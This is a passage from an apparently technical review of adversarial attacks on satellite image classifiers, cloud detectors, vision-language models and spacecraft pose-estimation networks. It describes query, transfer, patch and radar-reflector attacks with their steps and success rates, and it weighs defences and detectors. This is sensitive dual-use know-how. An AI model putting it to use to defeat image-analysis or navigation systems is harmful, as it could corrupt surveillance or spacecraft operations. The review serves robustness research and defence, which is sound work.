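| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Time at one query a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | 3.2 hours |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | 13.8 hours |
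| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | 31 days |

When the attacker sees only the top label and its probability, they cannot learn the score for "aircraft" from an image of a ship. The attack therefore starts from a picture of the target class and gradually blends in the original image while keeping the target class as the top label. When the attacker sees only labels, the attack replaces the missing score with a measure of how often the label stays the same after small random changes to the image. Each of these substitute scores takes many queries, which is why the query count jumps to 2.7 million.

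Queries can also cost money. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one commercial service of the time. At that price, the median attack would cost about $28 if the service returned all the class probabilities and $6,500 if it returned only labels. They also carried out a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service for general images that has several thousand classes and returns scores for at most ten. Guo and colleagues attacked the same service. These results show that a commercial interface does not in itself prevent an attack, but they do not show that any satellite-imagery service is vulnerable.

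### Searching with decisions alone

A label changes only when the score crosses the threshold. Small random changes to the cloudy image don't move its score that far, so every answer is "cloud" and the attacker learns nothing. Decision-based attacks therefore work at the decision boundary, where even a tiny change can flip the label. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) do this in a loop:

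1. Start with an image that the model already labels as the attacker wants. For an untargeted attack, this can be random noise.
2. Mix it with the original image, and keep halving the range of mixtures in which the label changes. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images.
3. Submit many small random changes to the image at the boundary. Average them, counting each one as positive if it gives the label the attacker wants and negative if it doesn't. The average estimates the direction of the gradient.
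4. Take a step in that direction, then return to step 2 with the new image. Over many rounds, the image moves closer to the original while keeping the wrong label.

At the boundary, a label gives the attacker almost as much information as a score. In the cloud detector, about 3,100 labels at the boundary would reveal the signs of the weights as accurately as the 4,000 scores did above. A deep network's boundary is curved, so the attacker has to estimate the direction again after each step.

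Chen and colleagues report that their attack needs significantly fewer queries than several earlier decision-based attacks, and *Back in Black* (2021) describes a later attack, QEBA, that needs fewer still. Even so, *Blacklight* (2020) estimates that the most efficient black-box attacks of the time took thousands of queries to make one adversarial example. A survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), shows an attack that used 10,000 queries to get a mousetrap classified as a "birdhouse". It adds that less visible changes generally take more queries, so an attacker who runs out of queries may still have a working example whose changes are easier to see.

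### Copying the model, then attacking the copy

In model extraction, the attacker collects images, records the target's answer to each, and trains a surrogate model to give the same answers. The attacker then computes adversarial examples on the surrogate with a white-box attack and submits them to the target. *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (2020) attributes an early version of this attack to Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow. The attacker must see the target's output for each image. Labels are enough, although scores give more information per image.

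An attacker can copy the cloud detector exactly. It has 10,000 weights and one constant, so exact scores for 10,001 sufficiently different images give the attacker enough linear equations to solve for all of them. This method doesn't work on a deep network, so the attacker has to make adversarial examples on an approximate copy and transfer them to the original. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues note that such examples don't always transfer, especially in targeted attacks. They estimate that earlier targeted attacks on large image classifiers, using either copies or pixel-by-pixel estimates, took around a million queries or more.

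Building a copy of the target model has two advantages over attacking the target directly through queries. The attacker makes the queries once and can then attack any number of images, whereas a gradient estimated for one image is of little use for the next. The queries also look less suspicious, because thousands of images of different harbours resemble ordinary customer use. A direct attack, as *Blacklight* points out, submits thousands of near-identical versions of one picture, which a provider could notice.

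### Which routes can reach a satellite?

Outsiders can seldom query an on-board model directly. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that models embedded in other systems may limit the number of queries or take too long to answer them. If a satellite discards cloudy images, an outsider might still infer the filter's decision from whether a picture appears in the catalogue. But with one pass a day, collecting 3,000 decisions would take more than eight years, and the attacker would have to alter the scene on the ground before each pass. An outsider's realistic option is therefore a transfer attack.

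A commercial image-analysis service may be much more exposed, depending on whose images it analyses. If customers upload their own images, an attacker can use all four routes. If the company analyses only images from its own satellites, a customer can't submit the altered images that score-based and decision-based attacks need. A customer who receives both the images and the results can still train a copy of the model, and the products ESA now distributes from Φsat-2 come close to providing both. The attacker would then have to place any adversarial example made on the copy in the scene itself, with the same difficulties as a painted deck.

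Attackers can sometimes use a public model as their surrogate instead of building one. Labelled satellite images are scarce and training is expensive, so developers often take a public model trained on ordinary photographs and retrain only its last layer or two. Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, show how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker looks for a change to the image that strongly activates chosen neurons in the public model. If the developer's model has kept those neurons, the same change distorts the input to its last layer. The attacker must guess correctly which public model the developer used, but doesn't need the developer's data or list of classes. Bai and colleagues report accuracy drops of 48% and 60% on two public sets of overhead images, UCM and AID.

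### How well do attacks transfer on images taken from above?

Xu and Ghamisi (2022) presented an early benchmark in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, using the same two datasets. UCM has 2,100 aerial images in 21 classes, such as "harbor" and "runway", and AID has 10,000 Google Earth images in 30 classes. They trained surrogate models on half of each dataset and altered the images in the other half.

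One method relies on the early layers of a network, which respond to simple patterns and are similar even in networks of different designs. It blends ten images from different classes into one meaningless picture, then changes the image under attack so that the surrogate's early layers respond to it as they do to the blend. It also uses momentum and the ordinary classification loss. A variant stitches together strips of the ten images instead of blending them.

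On AID, a basic repeated-step attack fooled the surrogate almost every time but fooled other networks on only 28% to 76% of images. The two new attacks fooled other networks on 47% to 94%. These figures include the roughly 4% to 10% of images that the networks misclassified without any attack. Xu and Ghamisi also published a fixed set of altered images, using one small network, ResNet18, to make those from UCM and AID. Fifteen other networks classified 90% to 98% of the original UCM images correctly, but only 17% to 41% of the altered ones. On the altered AID images, their accuracy fell to between 6% and 23%.

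These results are strong, but a real attacker would probably do less well. Xu and Ghamisi describe no separate training data for the target models, so the surrogates had apparently learned from the same images as the targets, which an outsider could rarely arrange. They give ε as 1 without stating the brightness scale, so the size of the change is hard to compare with other work. They also tested models that label every pixel, using one of them, FCN-8s, as the surrogate for altering the images. The altered images lowered those models' scores by 12 to 40 points out of 100 on a set of satellite images of Zurich, and by 33 to 70 points on aerial images of a German town.

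Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) later found little transfer between models. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* tested attacks on six models that compare two images of a place and report what has changed, such as farmland becoming buildings. On four public datasets, PGD with a budget of 2 out of 255 reduced the models' scores by an average of 88.11% when the attacker had the target's parameters, but by an average of 4.43% when the attacker used one of the other five models as a surrogate. The largest reduction with a surrogate was 26.59%, between two models built on the same type of image encoder (the part that turns pixels into features). Swapping the surrogate and target in that pair gave a reduction of 12.76%.

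The two studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in task, budget and how they measure success. The later one also used plain PGD, with nothing to improve transfer. Yu and colleagues warn that weak transfer doesn't make a model safe from black-box attacks, because they did not try better surrogates, queries to the target or attacks designed to transfer. An operator can conclude little more than that an unusual architecture hinders a careless attacker.

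Attacks designed to transfer now work on models that describe images in words. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to make such a model describe one overhead image as another, such as a residential area as a car park. Their surrogates are five versions of CLIP, a public family of models that link images with text. At each of 300 steps, the method moves the image's features towards those of the target image, both for the whole scene and for the half of its patches that matter most to the change, and averages the result over the five surrogates. It also shuffles blocks of the image at random so that the change doesn't depend too closely on one layout.

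Fu and colleagues used 500 pairs of images from public datasets and allowed pixel changes of up to 16 out of 255, eight times the limit used by Yu and colleagues. They counted an attack as successful if a language model rated the new description as more than 0.5 similar to the description of the target image. This is a lenient standard, and a description that passes may match the target only in part. None of the unaltered images passed. The attack succeeded on 71% to 88% of images against five openly available models, two of them built for remote sensing. Against GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from 2025, it succeeded on 50.0% of images when the targets came from one dataset and 70.6% when they came from the other.

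GPT-5-mini may have been more resistant because its design is less like the surrogates'. Vision-language models typically contain a ready-made image encoder, often from CLIP, so the surrogates may have closely resembled part of the open models. Using several surrogates usually helped, but not always. An older attack on a model called InstructBLIP achieved 22.0% with the best single surrogate and 42.0% with all five. Against GPT-5-mini, the same attack achieved 11.8% with the best single surrogate and 8.8% with all five.

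Differences in preprocessing could matter as much as differences in model design, but none of the studies by Xu and Ghamisi, Yu and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues measured their effect. They all gave altered digital files directly to the models. A satellite service may compress, correct and resize an image before a model receives it. Like camera blur, this processing can cancel out a fine pattern, and an attacker who has never seen the processing chain can't easily plan for it.

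## Can evasion attacks defeat the analysis of satellite images?

Evasion attacks can defeat the models that analyse satellite images if the attacker can alter the image file. There is much weaker evidence that altering the scene on the ground also works. Researchers have photographed printed patches from a building and from a drone, but the main experiments on satellite images added the patterns digitally.

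An attacker needs access to the image file somewhere between the sensor and the model to alter it. They can then set each pixel exactly, and only later processing can spoil the change. Changing the scene itself requires no such access, but the change has to remain effective despite distance, weather, viewing angle, the sensor's resolution and preprocessing.

Most research on evasion attacks has altered image files. Xu and Ghamisi cite early examples on optical, radar and hyperspectral images (hyperspectral images record many narrow bands of the spectrum). Fu and colleagues list attacks on object detectors and on models that label every pixel.

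### Fog that exists only in the file

FogFool, the method in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, makes the altered image look hazy. It generates artificial fog from Perlin noise, a computer-graphics technique for producing random but smooth patterns. It adds together six layers of this noise, each twice as fine and half as strong as the one before, and mixes the result into the image, making each pixel 60% fog and 40% original. Over 20 steps, it uses the model's gradient to adjust the fog, smoothing it after each step to keep it looking natural.

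The researchers trained eight image classifiers on each of two public datasets of overhead images, UCM and NWPU-RESISC45. They removed the "cloud" class from NWPU-RESISC45, which left 30,800 images in 44 classes. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, FogFool changed the answer on an average of 96.79% of the UCM test images that the model had classified correctly, and on 99.96% of those from NWPU-RESISC45. The fog alone doesn't explain this, because unoptimised fog of the same density left most of the models with over 90% of their normal accuracy.

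The researchers tested FogFool only on image files, and their settings suggest that real fog could not reproduce the attack. Each of the 20 steps changes the fog by at most 1/255 of its range, and the blending roughly halves the effect, so the optimised part of the change moves a pixel by no more than about 10 of 255 brightness levels. A UCM pixel covers about 0.3 metres of ground. An attacker using real fog would therefore have to control its density to within a few per cent at a scale of about a metre. FogFool is in effect an ordinary digital attack hidden under a layer of nearly harmless fog. It could still help an intruder who already has access to the files, because an analyst who opened the image would see haze and have no reason to be suspicious.

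Preprocessing images can make FogFool much less effective. Against ResNet50, strong JPEG compression cut FogFool's success rate from 96.6% to 30.1% and plain PGD's from 100% to 21.6%. Against another network, FogFool still succeeded 68.3% of the time after a smoothing filter, compared with 23.8% for PGD. FogFool's smooth pattern therefore survives smoothing much better than PGD's fine one, but compression stopped most attacks of both kinds.

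FogFool's fog, computed on three surrogate models, fooled five other networks on an average of 51.58% of UCM images and 83.74% of NWPU-RESISC45 images. The best competing method scored 50.60% and 76.25%. FogFool's narrow lead on UCM came from two older networks, and the competing method did better on the other three. Comparisons with ordinary attacks are rough because FogFool has no fixed limit on how much it changes an image. According to the same paper, an earlier method, *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024), makes cloud patterns by querying the target model but cannot make the model output a chosen label.

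### One pattern, many passes

An attacker who paints a pattern on a roof has to mislead the model each time a satellite passes over. Between passes, crops grow, shadows move, and haze comes and goes. The satellite may also view the site from a different angle, and the attacker can't easily change the pattern to suit. Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) simulated the problem of misleading a model on every pass in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, which they believed was the first study of adversarial examples in visible-light satellite images.

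They attacked a classifier that assigns each scene one of 63 uses, such as "hospital" or "stadium". The images came from Functional Map of the World, a public dataset that shows the same places on different dates. They kept 66 places with at least eight suitable images each. An image was suitable if the classifier labelled it correctly, the sun was high, there was little cloud and the satellite was not far from overhead. For each attack, they computed a square of coloured tiles, each representing half a metre of ground, and pasted it into the centre of the images at the correct scale. The attacks were white-box and were meant to make the classifier choose one of four wrong labels, such as "park".

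A square computed from a single image of the place made the classifier give the chosen label in 11.9% of cases when it was 30 metres wide and 19.2% when it was 50 metres wide. With four images, the figures rose to 31.3% and 53.1%. The largest square caused a wrong answer of any kind in 67.3% of cases. Attacks succeeded more often when the square covered more pixels.

These rates appear to cover all the images of a place, including those used to compute the square. With eight images per place, a square that worked only on the four it was computed from would score 50%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how a pattern would perform on later passes. In one example, a square made the classifier label a helipad as an office building in one image but had no effect on a very similar second image. Czaja and colleagues also report no test with a random square, so some of the errors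 may have occurred because a large opaque object covered the middle of the scene.

### Printed patches on and around cars

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) went further and printed their patches. They used about 25,000 public overhead images to train YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, to find cars. The detector gives each possible object a score from 0 to 1, and they counted a car as detected if it scored at least 0.5.

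The researchers made two kinds of patch. One was a sheet of paper, 1.19 by 0.84 metres, for the roof of a car. The other consisted of three strips, each 3.2 by 0.2 metres, laid on the ground around the car so that nobody had to touch it. They knew the detector's parameters and computed the patches on photographs of the two test sites, a street that they filmed from 40 metres up in a building and a car park that they filmed from a drone at 60 metres.

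On the street, the roof sheets lowered the scores of two cars by 66% to 80%, and still worked when the cars were moving. The strips lowered one car's score by 57% and the other's by 25%. In the car park, the roof sheets lowered a blue car's score by 79%, a grey car's by 49% and a white car's by 25%. Du and colleagues summarise the range as 25% to 85%, although the highest figure they list for any car is 80%.

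A patch can lower a car's score without hiding the car. If a car scores 0.9 without a patch, a 25% reduction leaves it at about 0.68, and the detector still finds it. A 49% reduction brings the score to 0.46, just below the threshold.

The field test also lacked a comparison with random printed patterns. In digital tests on car-park images, random patterns lowered the scores by an average of 51%, more than the optimised sheet did on the real white car. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, later ran similar digital tests on the street scene. Optimised roof patches reduced average precision, which accounts for both missed cars and false alarms, from 56.22% to 5.98%. Random patches reduced it to 20.01%, so merely covering the roof accounted for nearly three-quarters of the drop. Woo and Lee's table of physical results repeats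 the figures from Du and colleagues, so it isn't a second field test.

Digital tests also did not predict which patch would work best outdoors. On images of the street, the strips lowered scores by 81% and the roof sheet by 71%, but outdoors the roof sheet worked better. Simulating rain, snow and fog while computing the patches did not help them lower scores in either study, although Woo and Lee's weather-trained patches lowered average precision slightly more than the others did.

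### How much of a patch can a satellite record?

A drone at 60 metres can record far more detail than a satellite. The number of pixels an object fills is roughly its area divided by the area of ground that one pixel covers. A square panel 3 metres wide covers 9 square metres, so it fills 9/100 of a 10-metre pixel, which covers 100 square metres.

| Object | 10 m pixels | 1 m pixels | 0.3 m pixels |
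|---|---|---|---|
| 3-metre square panel | 0.09 | 9 | 100 |
| Roof sheet from the car experiment (1 m²) | 0.01 | 1 | 11 |
| 50-metre square | 25 | 2,500 | about 27,800 |
| Ship's deck, 200 by 30 metres | 60 | 6,000 | about 67,000 |

A panel 3 metres square is too small to show a pattern in an image with 10-metre resolution. Repainting it from black to white changes a pixel's value by at most 0.09 on the 0–1 scale. At 1-metre resolution, the panel fills nine pixels if it lines up with the pixel grid. If it is offset by half a pixel in both directions, it fills only four, and the pixels around them mix the panel with its surroundings. At 0.3-metre resolution, it covers about 100 pixels, which is enough for a coarse pattern, although the atmosphere and optics will blur it.

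The digital design for the roof sheet had 32,000 pixels, but a satellite with 0.3-metre resolution would capture the sheet in the equivalent of 11. The strips on the ground are narrower than one satellite pixel, so the image would always blend them with the road. The drone results therefore can't be assumed to hold from orbit. An attacker would need larger tiles or a much larger surface, which would be much easier for the owner of a ship than for the owner of a car.

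### Radar changes the materials

Resolution limits an attacker less when the satellite uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR). A SAR satellite transmits microwave pulses as it moves and combines the echoes into an image, even at night or through cloud. A printed pattern is of little use against SAR, but a corner reflector, made of metal plates at right angles, sends much of the pulse straight back to the radar. Even a reflector smaller than a pixel can therefore make that pixel bright.

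*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attack with reflectors placed on and around a target such as a tank. Unlike earlier simulations, it does not assume that the attacker knows the radar's viewing direction and can aim each reflector accordingly. It calculates how the echo from each reflector varies with direction, passes the echoes through the same steps that turn real ones into an image, and searches for positions and orientations that work from many directions. This is the same idea as Expectation Over Transformation. With four reflectors and full knowledge of the model, the attack fooled AConvNet, a network designed for radar images, 69.1% of the time.

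Modelling the physics in this way matters because an ordinary perturbation budget doesn't ensure that a radar attack is physically possible. A change can be tiny in every pixel and still be one that no arrangement of objects could produce. However, a radar attack doesn't need to be as subtle. People find SAR images hard to read, as Lemeire and colleagues point out, so an operator is more likely to rely on the model and less likely to notice anything odd in the image.

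Lemeire and colleagues also say that nobody has yet physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR system. Their result is good evidence that a fixed set of reflectors doesn't have to be aimed at a known radar, but weaker evidence that the attack would work in the field, where a reflector may be slightly bent or out of place and the attacker may not have access to the model.

### Fooling a cloud detector with paint

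A multispectral camera records several bands of the spectrum, including some that people can't see. An attacker can't choose the brightness in each band separately, because every material reflects the bands in fixed proportions. But an attacker could exploit the invisible bands with a surface that looks natural in visible light and misleads the model in the near infrared.

Many of the researchers who had attacked the car detector tested both effects on a cloud detector. In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, Du, Law and colleagues (2021) rebuilt CloudScout, the network designed for ESA's Φ-Sat-1, from its published description. They trained it on public images from the Sentinel-2A satellite, so they attacked a copy of the design, not the model that flew. Like the original, the copy uses three bands (two in or near the blue and one in the near infrared)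 and labels each scene as a whole "cloudy" or "not cloudy". It classified 95% of test images correctly.

The researchers measured how 80 exterior paints reflect light in each of Sentinel-2A's 13 bands, allowed for the spectrum of sunlight, and computed a pattern in which every pixel was a mixture of these paints. The calculation favoured patterns that made the model report cloud. It also varied each pattern's position, rotation and brightness so that the pattern would work anywhere in a scene. It could also favour colours close to a single existing paint, or a pattern that blended into hills or desert in visible light. The attack assumed white-box access to the model, which was more realistic than usual because the model's design and details of its training data were public.

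The pattern measured 100 by 100 pixels. Du and colleagues pasted it into 400 scenes that the detector had correctly labelled as clear.

| Pattern in the scene | Scenes still labelled clear |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any values, ignoring the paints | 3% |
| Mixtures of the 80 paints | 12% |
| Mixtures close to a single paint | 19% |
| The same, camouflaged for hills | 28% |
| The same, camouflaged for desert | 37% |

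Each practical restriction made the attack weaker, but even the most restricted pattern made the detector classify most of the clear scenes as cloudy. The pattern covers less than 4% of the image, whereas the training labels called a scene cloudy only if cloud covered more than 30% of it in the first stage of training and more than 70% in the second. The network had therefore evidently learned something other than how much of the scene was white.

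The main obstacle is the pattern's size. At 20 metres per pixel, it would be 2 kilometres wide and cover 4 square kilometres. Du and colleagues note that airports and solar farms can be larger, but they couldn't afford to build the pattern or arrange for a satellite to photograph it, so all their results are digital. Splitting the pattern into four squares with the same total area didn't help: 62% of scenes were still labelled clear when the squares were close together, and 87% when they were spread out.

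Using more spectral bands made the attack much less effective. When Du and colleagues gave the detector all 13 bands and computed a new pattern against it, it still classified 96% of the scenes as clear. Two larger networks that used only three bands classified just 38% and 25% as clear, so the improvement probably came from the bands, not the size of the model. Du and colleagues suggest that it is harder to mislead the model in 13 bands at once. But the test used only these 80 paints, and an attacker with other materials might do better.

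### What happens when the filter is wrong?

If a satellite discards cloudy images, an error by its cloud detector can destroy information. Suppose someone paints such a pattern a few kilometres from the harbour. Each scene in the experiment is about 10 kilometres wide, so the pattern and the harbour can fall in the same one. If the detector labels that scene cloudy, the satellite deletes its image of every ship, road and building in about 100 square kilometres. The attacker does not need to touch the harbour, and the paint can cause the same error on the next clear day.

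The operator receives an ordinary report of cloud. Du and colleagues cite an estimate that two-thirds of the Earth's surface is under cloud at any time. If the harbour were cloudy that often and each pass were independent, five cloudy passes in a row would happen by chance about 13% of the time and ten in a row about 2%. With one pass every five days, ten passes would take about seven weeks. Cloudy days cluster, so an operator might reasonably wait longer before suspecting a fault, although in a desert two or three such reports would already look strange. A weather report or another satellite's picture could reveal the error sooner, but only if someone compared it with the detector's output. Correcting the detector would save future images but would not recover those already deleted.

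The opposite error, labelling a cloudy scene as clear, wastes radio capacity, but the operator normally still receives an image. Du and colleagues did not test an attack that causes this error.

If the ship counter on the ground misses a ship, the image remains in the archive, where an analyst can open it and might even see the paint on the deck. Another model can also recount the ships, and engineers can run a corrected model over old images. But operators use models because they have more images than people can check, so a missed ship may stay missed unless something else draws attention to that harbour on that day. A correction may also arrive too late for a decision that depended on the count, such as where to send a patrol boat.

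## Can evasion attacks mislead spacecraft navigation?

An evasion attack on a camera-based navigation network has made a simulated spacecraft miss its destination. The simulated spacecraft acted directly on the network's output, but a real one would normally pass each estimate through a filter, which removes some errors and lets others through. The main experiments on spacecraft navigation left out this filter, and all of them took place in simulators or laboratories.

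### From one image to a pose

*Pose Estimation for Non-Cooperative Spacecraft Rendezvous Using Neural Networks* (Sharma and D'Amico, 2019) describes a way to estimate a target spacecraft's pose (its position and orientation) with a single camera, which needs less mass and power than a laser ranger or a pair of cameras. One branch of a neural network draws a box around the target in the image. Two other branches compare the contents of the box with a set of predefined orientations and combine the closest ones to estimate the target's orientation. A conventional calculation then finds the position at which a wire-frame model of the target, turned to that orientation, would fit tightly inside the box.

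The calculation starts from a rough distance:

distance ≈ focal length × true size / size in the image

Suppose the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels and the target is 4 metres across. The bounding box is about 67 pixels across at 60 metres and 400 pixels across at 10 metres. An attack that shrinks the box by 3 pixels adds 2.8 metres to the distance estimate at 60 metres, but only 8 centimetres at 10 metres. Close to the target, where a mistake is most dangerous, the attacker has to shrink the box by many more pixels to cause the same error.

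Some networks locate known points on the target, such as the corners of a solar panel, and a Perspective-n-Point solver uses them to compute the target's position and orientation, or pose. If an attack displaces one point, the points may no longer fit any pose of a rigid object, and software can check for this mismatch. Other networks estimate the pose directly from the image, so there are no intermediate points to check.

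### What a filter absorbs

A navigation filter, usually some form of Kalman filter, predicts the current position from the previous estimate and the known motion. It then corrects the prediction with the camera's measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The gain K lies between 0 and 1 in this simple case, and is small when the camera is less reliable than the prediction. Suppose K is 0.2 and the spacecraft is holding its position. If one frame gives a distance that is wrong by 5 metres, the estimate moves by 1 metre. Correct frames then reduce the error to 0.8 metres, then 0.64 metres, and to about 0.1 metres after ten frames. Many filters also reject any measurement too far from the prediction. A filter with a limit of 1 metre would reject the false frame, leaving the estimate unaffected.

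If every frame is wrong by 0.9 metres in the same direction, the filter accepts every measurement, and after ten frames the estimate is wrong by 0.8 metres. An attacker can do more damage by increasing the error by 0.1 metres per frame. Each false measurement then stays within 0.5 metres of the filter's prediction, but after 100 frames the estimate is wrong by 9.6 metres. The guidance software uses that estimate to choose the next manoeuvre, so the spacecraft itself moves to the wrong place. A second instrument, such as a laser ranger, could reveal the error.

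To do this, the attacker needs a targeted attack that controls the size and direction of the error in every frame. The result also depends on the filter's settings. *Test-Time Adaptation for Keypoint-Based Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Predicted-View Synthesis* (2024) cites a spacecraft filter that adapts to the network's uncertainty. This should help with poor images, but if an attack made the network overconfident, the filter could give the false measurements more weight.

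### FGSM during a simulated rendezvous

Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, attacked a network that outputs the pose directly. They rendered 32,500 images from 13 simulated approaches, in which a camera moved from 60 metres to 10 metres from a model of the satellite Jason-1, and kept a fifth for testing. On unaltered test images, the network's average error was 0.49 metres in position and 0.68 degrees in orientation.

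Wang and colleagues used FGSM with full knowledge of the network, at six values of ε from 0.01 to 1. They show the pose errors in a bar chart without stating the exact figures. They report that the errors grew with ε, and that the orientation error was fairly stable between 0.01 and 0.1 but rose dramatically above 0.3. Their description implies that pixel brightness ranged from 0 to 1, so the largest errors came from easily visible changes to the images.

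They then connected the network to a simple guidance scheme that moved the camera up to 1 metre per step towards a point 10 metres from the target. An approach failed if the camera missed this point by more than 1 metre. The attack began at one of six distances and lasted 5, 10, 15 or 20 frames. A table in the 2025 journal version of the paper lists one outcome for each of these 24 combinations at each of five budgets, along with the accuracy of a detector that Wang and colleagues built to recognise attacked frames.

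| ε | Brightness levels out of 255 | Approaches that missed, out of 24 | Detector accuracy, simulation | Detector accuracy, laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 128 | 13 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 77 | 13 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 26 | 2 | 99.97% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 13 | 10 | 99.99% | 98.44% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0 | 97.67% | 90.44% |

The attack caused ten misses with a budget of 0.05 but only two with a budget of 0.1, although the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does. FGSM's single step may have overshot, or the difference may be largely due to chance, since each combination has only one outcome. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attack of more than 15 frames usually causes a miss if it begins within 30 metres of the target. At 0.1, however, only one of the three 20-frame attacks that began within that range caused a miss.

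The guidance scheme probably makes the attack look more dangerous than it is. An approach takes about 50 steps, so a 20-frame attack covers two-fifths of it, and no filter smooths the estimates. The published equation also sets the camera's next position to the *estimated* position minus 1 metre. If the simulation follows the equation literally, a camera at 30 metres that the network places at 35 metres moves to 34 metres instead of 29, a jump no real spacecraft could make.

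In another respect, the attack was weaker than it could have been. FGSM here increased the distance between the estimate and the true pose, so it tended to push each estimate further in the direction it was already wrong. If the network's ordinary errors point in different directions from frame to frame, the attack's errors will too, and a filter would average many of them away. An attacker who pushed every estimate in the same direction might do more harm with smaller errors. This version of FGSM also uses the true pose, which an attacker on a real mission might not know exactly.

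### Detecting the attack from feature attributions

The detector examines how the network arrived at its estimate by using feature attributions, the shares of a model's output that a method assigns to each input. If the network's average estimate is 35 metres and its estimate for the current image is 30 metres, the attributions add up to −5 metres. An attacked image might produce the same total from an unusual combination of attributions.

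To detect attacks, Wang and colleagues used a method called DeepSHAP, which compares the current image with a set of ordinary ones, here 1,000 training images. One of the network's last layers condenses each image into 1,000 numbers, and DeepSHAP estimates how much each number contributes to each of the network's nine outputs, three for position and six for orientation. A second network uses these 9,000 estimates, called attributions, to label the image as attacked or normal. Computing attributions for 1,000 numbers takes much less computation than for more than a million pixel values. Wang and colleagues say this could make the method fast enough for use in flight, but they don't report how long it takes.

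After training on 15,000 normal and 15,000 attacked examples, the detector correctly classified an average of 99.21% of frames in three new simulated approaches. A retrained version averaged 96.29% on laboratory photographs. The results for the individual attack budgets average slightly higher, at 99.5% for the simulated approaches and 97.8% for the photographs, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The detector was least accurate at the smallest budget, which caused no misses in the simulated approaches.

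Accuracy reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, and Wang and colleagues don't report the two separately. The false alarm rate matters because most approaches will involve no attack. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of normal frames, a 2,500-frame approach would produce 25 false alarms.

The attacker had full knowledge of the pose network but did not try to evade the detector. FGSM increased only the pose network's loss, and the detector had trained on FGSM examples at the same perturbation budgets. The detector's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker tries to mislead both networks at once.

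### From altered photographs to projected light

For the laboratory test, Wang and colleagues built a one-ninth scale model of Jason-1. A robot arm moved a camera towards it, and a motion-capture system recorded the true positions. The researchers took three sets of 750 photographs, blacked out the background and applied FGSM to the files. This exposed the detector to real sensor noise and lighting, but the attack was still digital.

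The attack greatly increased the position error, but the orientation error typically stayed below 1 degree at every attack budget. The model satellite didn't rotate during the photography, so this result is weak evidence of how well the network would judge the orientation of a tumbling target. The position estimates were also poor before any attack. ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024), a summary of the project it funded, reports an average position error of about 1.43 metres on the laboratory photographs, more than the 1-metre tolerance in the simulated approach.

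The project then tried a physical attack, using a projector to cast the computed pattern onto the target. The detector's accuracy fell to 80%. ESA suggests that the lighting and the camera's image processing may have contributed. The summary doesn't report how far the projected pattern moved the pose estimate, so the experiment shows that physical attacks are harder to detect but not that they work. In orbit, sunlight might also make the projected pattern harder for the camera to pick up.

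The same project simulated a Mars landing in which three models, trained by reinforcement learning, controlled the descent in turn. The lander touched down safely in all 300 unattacked tests and in every test with an FGSM budget of 1/255, but stronger attacks could make it perform poorly. One detector classified 97.89% of frames correctly when the attack continued until touchdown, and 92.92% when it lasted only 30 steps. After a short attack, the images were normal again, but the lander could be at a position or speed it had never encountered in training, and the detector had to distinguish this from a continuing attack.

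### Rotations, craters and distance travelled

Wang and colleagues say they were the first to study attacks on spacecraft pose estimation, but *Resilient machine learning in space systems* had already tested several attacks and reported that one based on optimisation performed well. Later research on pose estimation suggests that gradient attacks don't always find the worst case.

Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested a keypoint network against changes in rotation and contrast. Standard gradient attacks, including a variant of PGD, often did worse than trying random values. Random noise was weak against the cloud detector, but that attacker had to choose 10,000 pixel values. A rotation may involve only one angle, which random trials can cover well. The error can also rise and fall many times as the angle changes,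 so an attack that follows the gradient from one angle may reach only a minor peak.

Theau and Ducoffe use global Lipschitzian optimisation, which relies on a limit to how fast the error can change. Suppose the error is 0.2 metres at a rotation of 10 degrees and can change by at most 0.1 metres per degree. At 12 degrees it can't exceed 0.4 metres, even if nobody has tested that angle. Their research is aimed at vision-based navigation and autonomous landing. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) presents another method for proving limits on pose errors, which starts from the accuracy that the whole system requires. The method allocates the permitted error to each keypoint separately, which makes the result conservative.

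A spacecraft near the Moon can navigate by craters. *AI-Enabled Crater-Based Navigation for Lunar Mapping* (2025) describes the usual sequence, in which software detects craters in an image, matches them with a catalogue and calculates the spacecraft's position and orientation. *Lunar Terrain Relative Navigation Using a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) passes a network's crater detections to an extended Kalman filter, which estimates position and velocity. *Deep Learning-Based Lunar Crater Terrain Relative Navigation* (2026) reports that missed craters and false matches directly affect such a filter.

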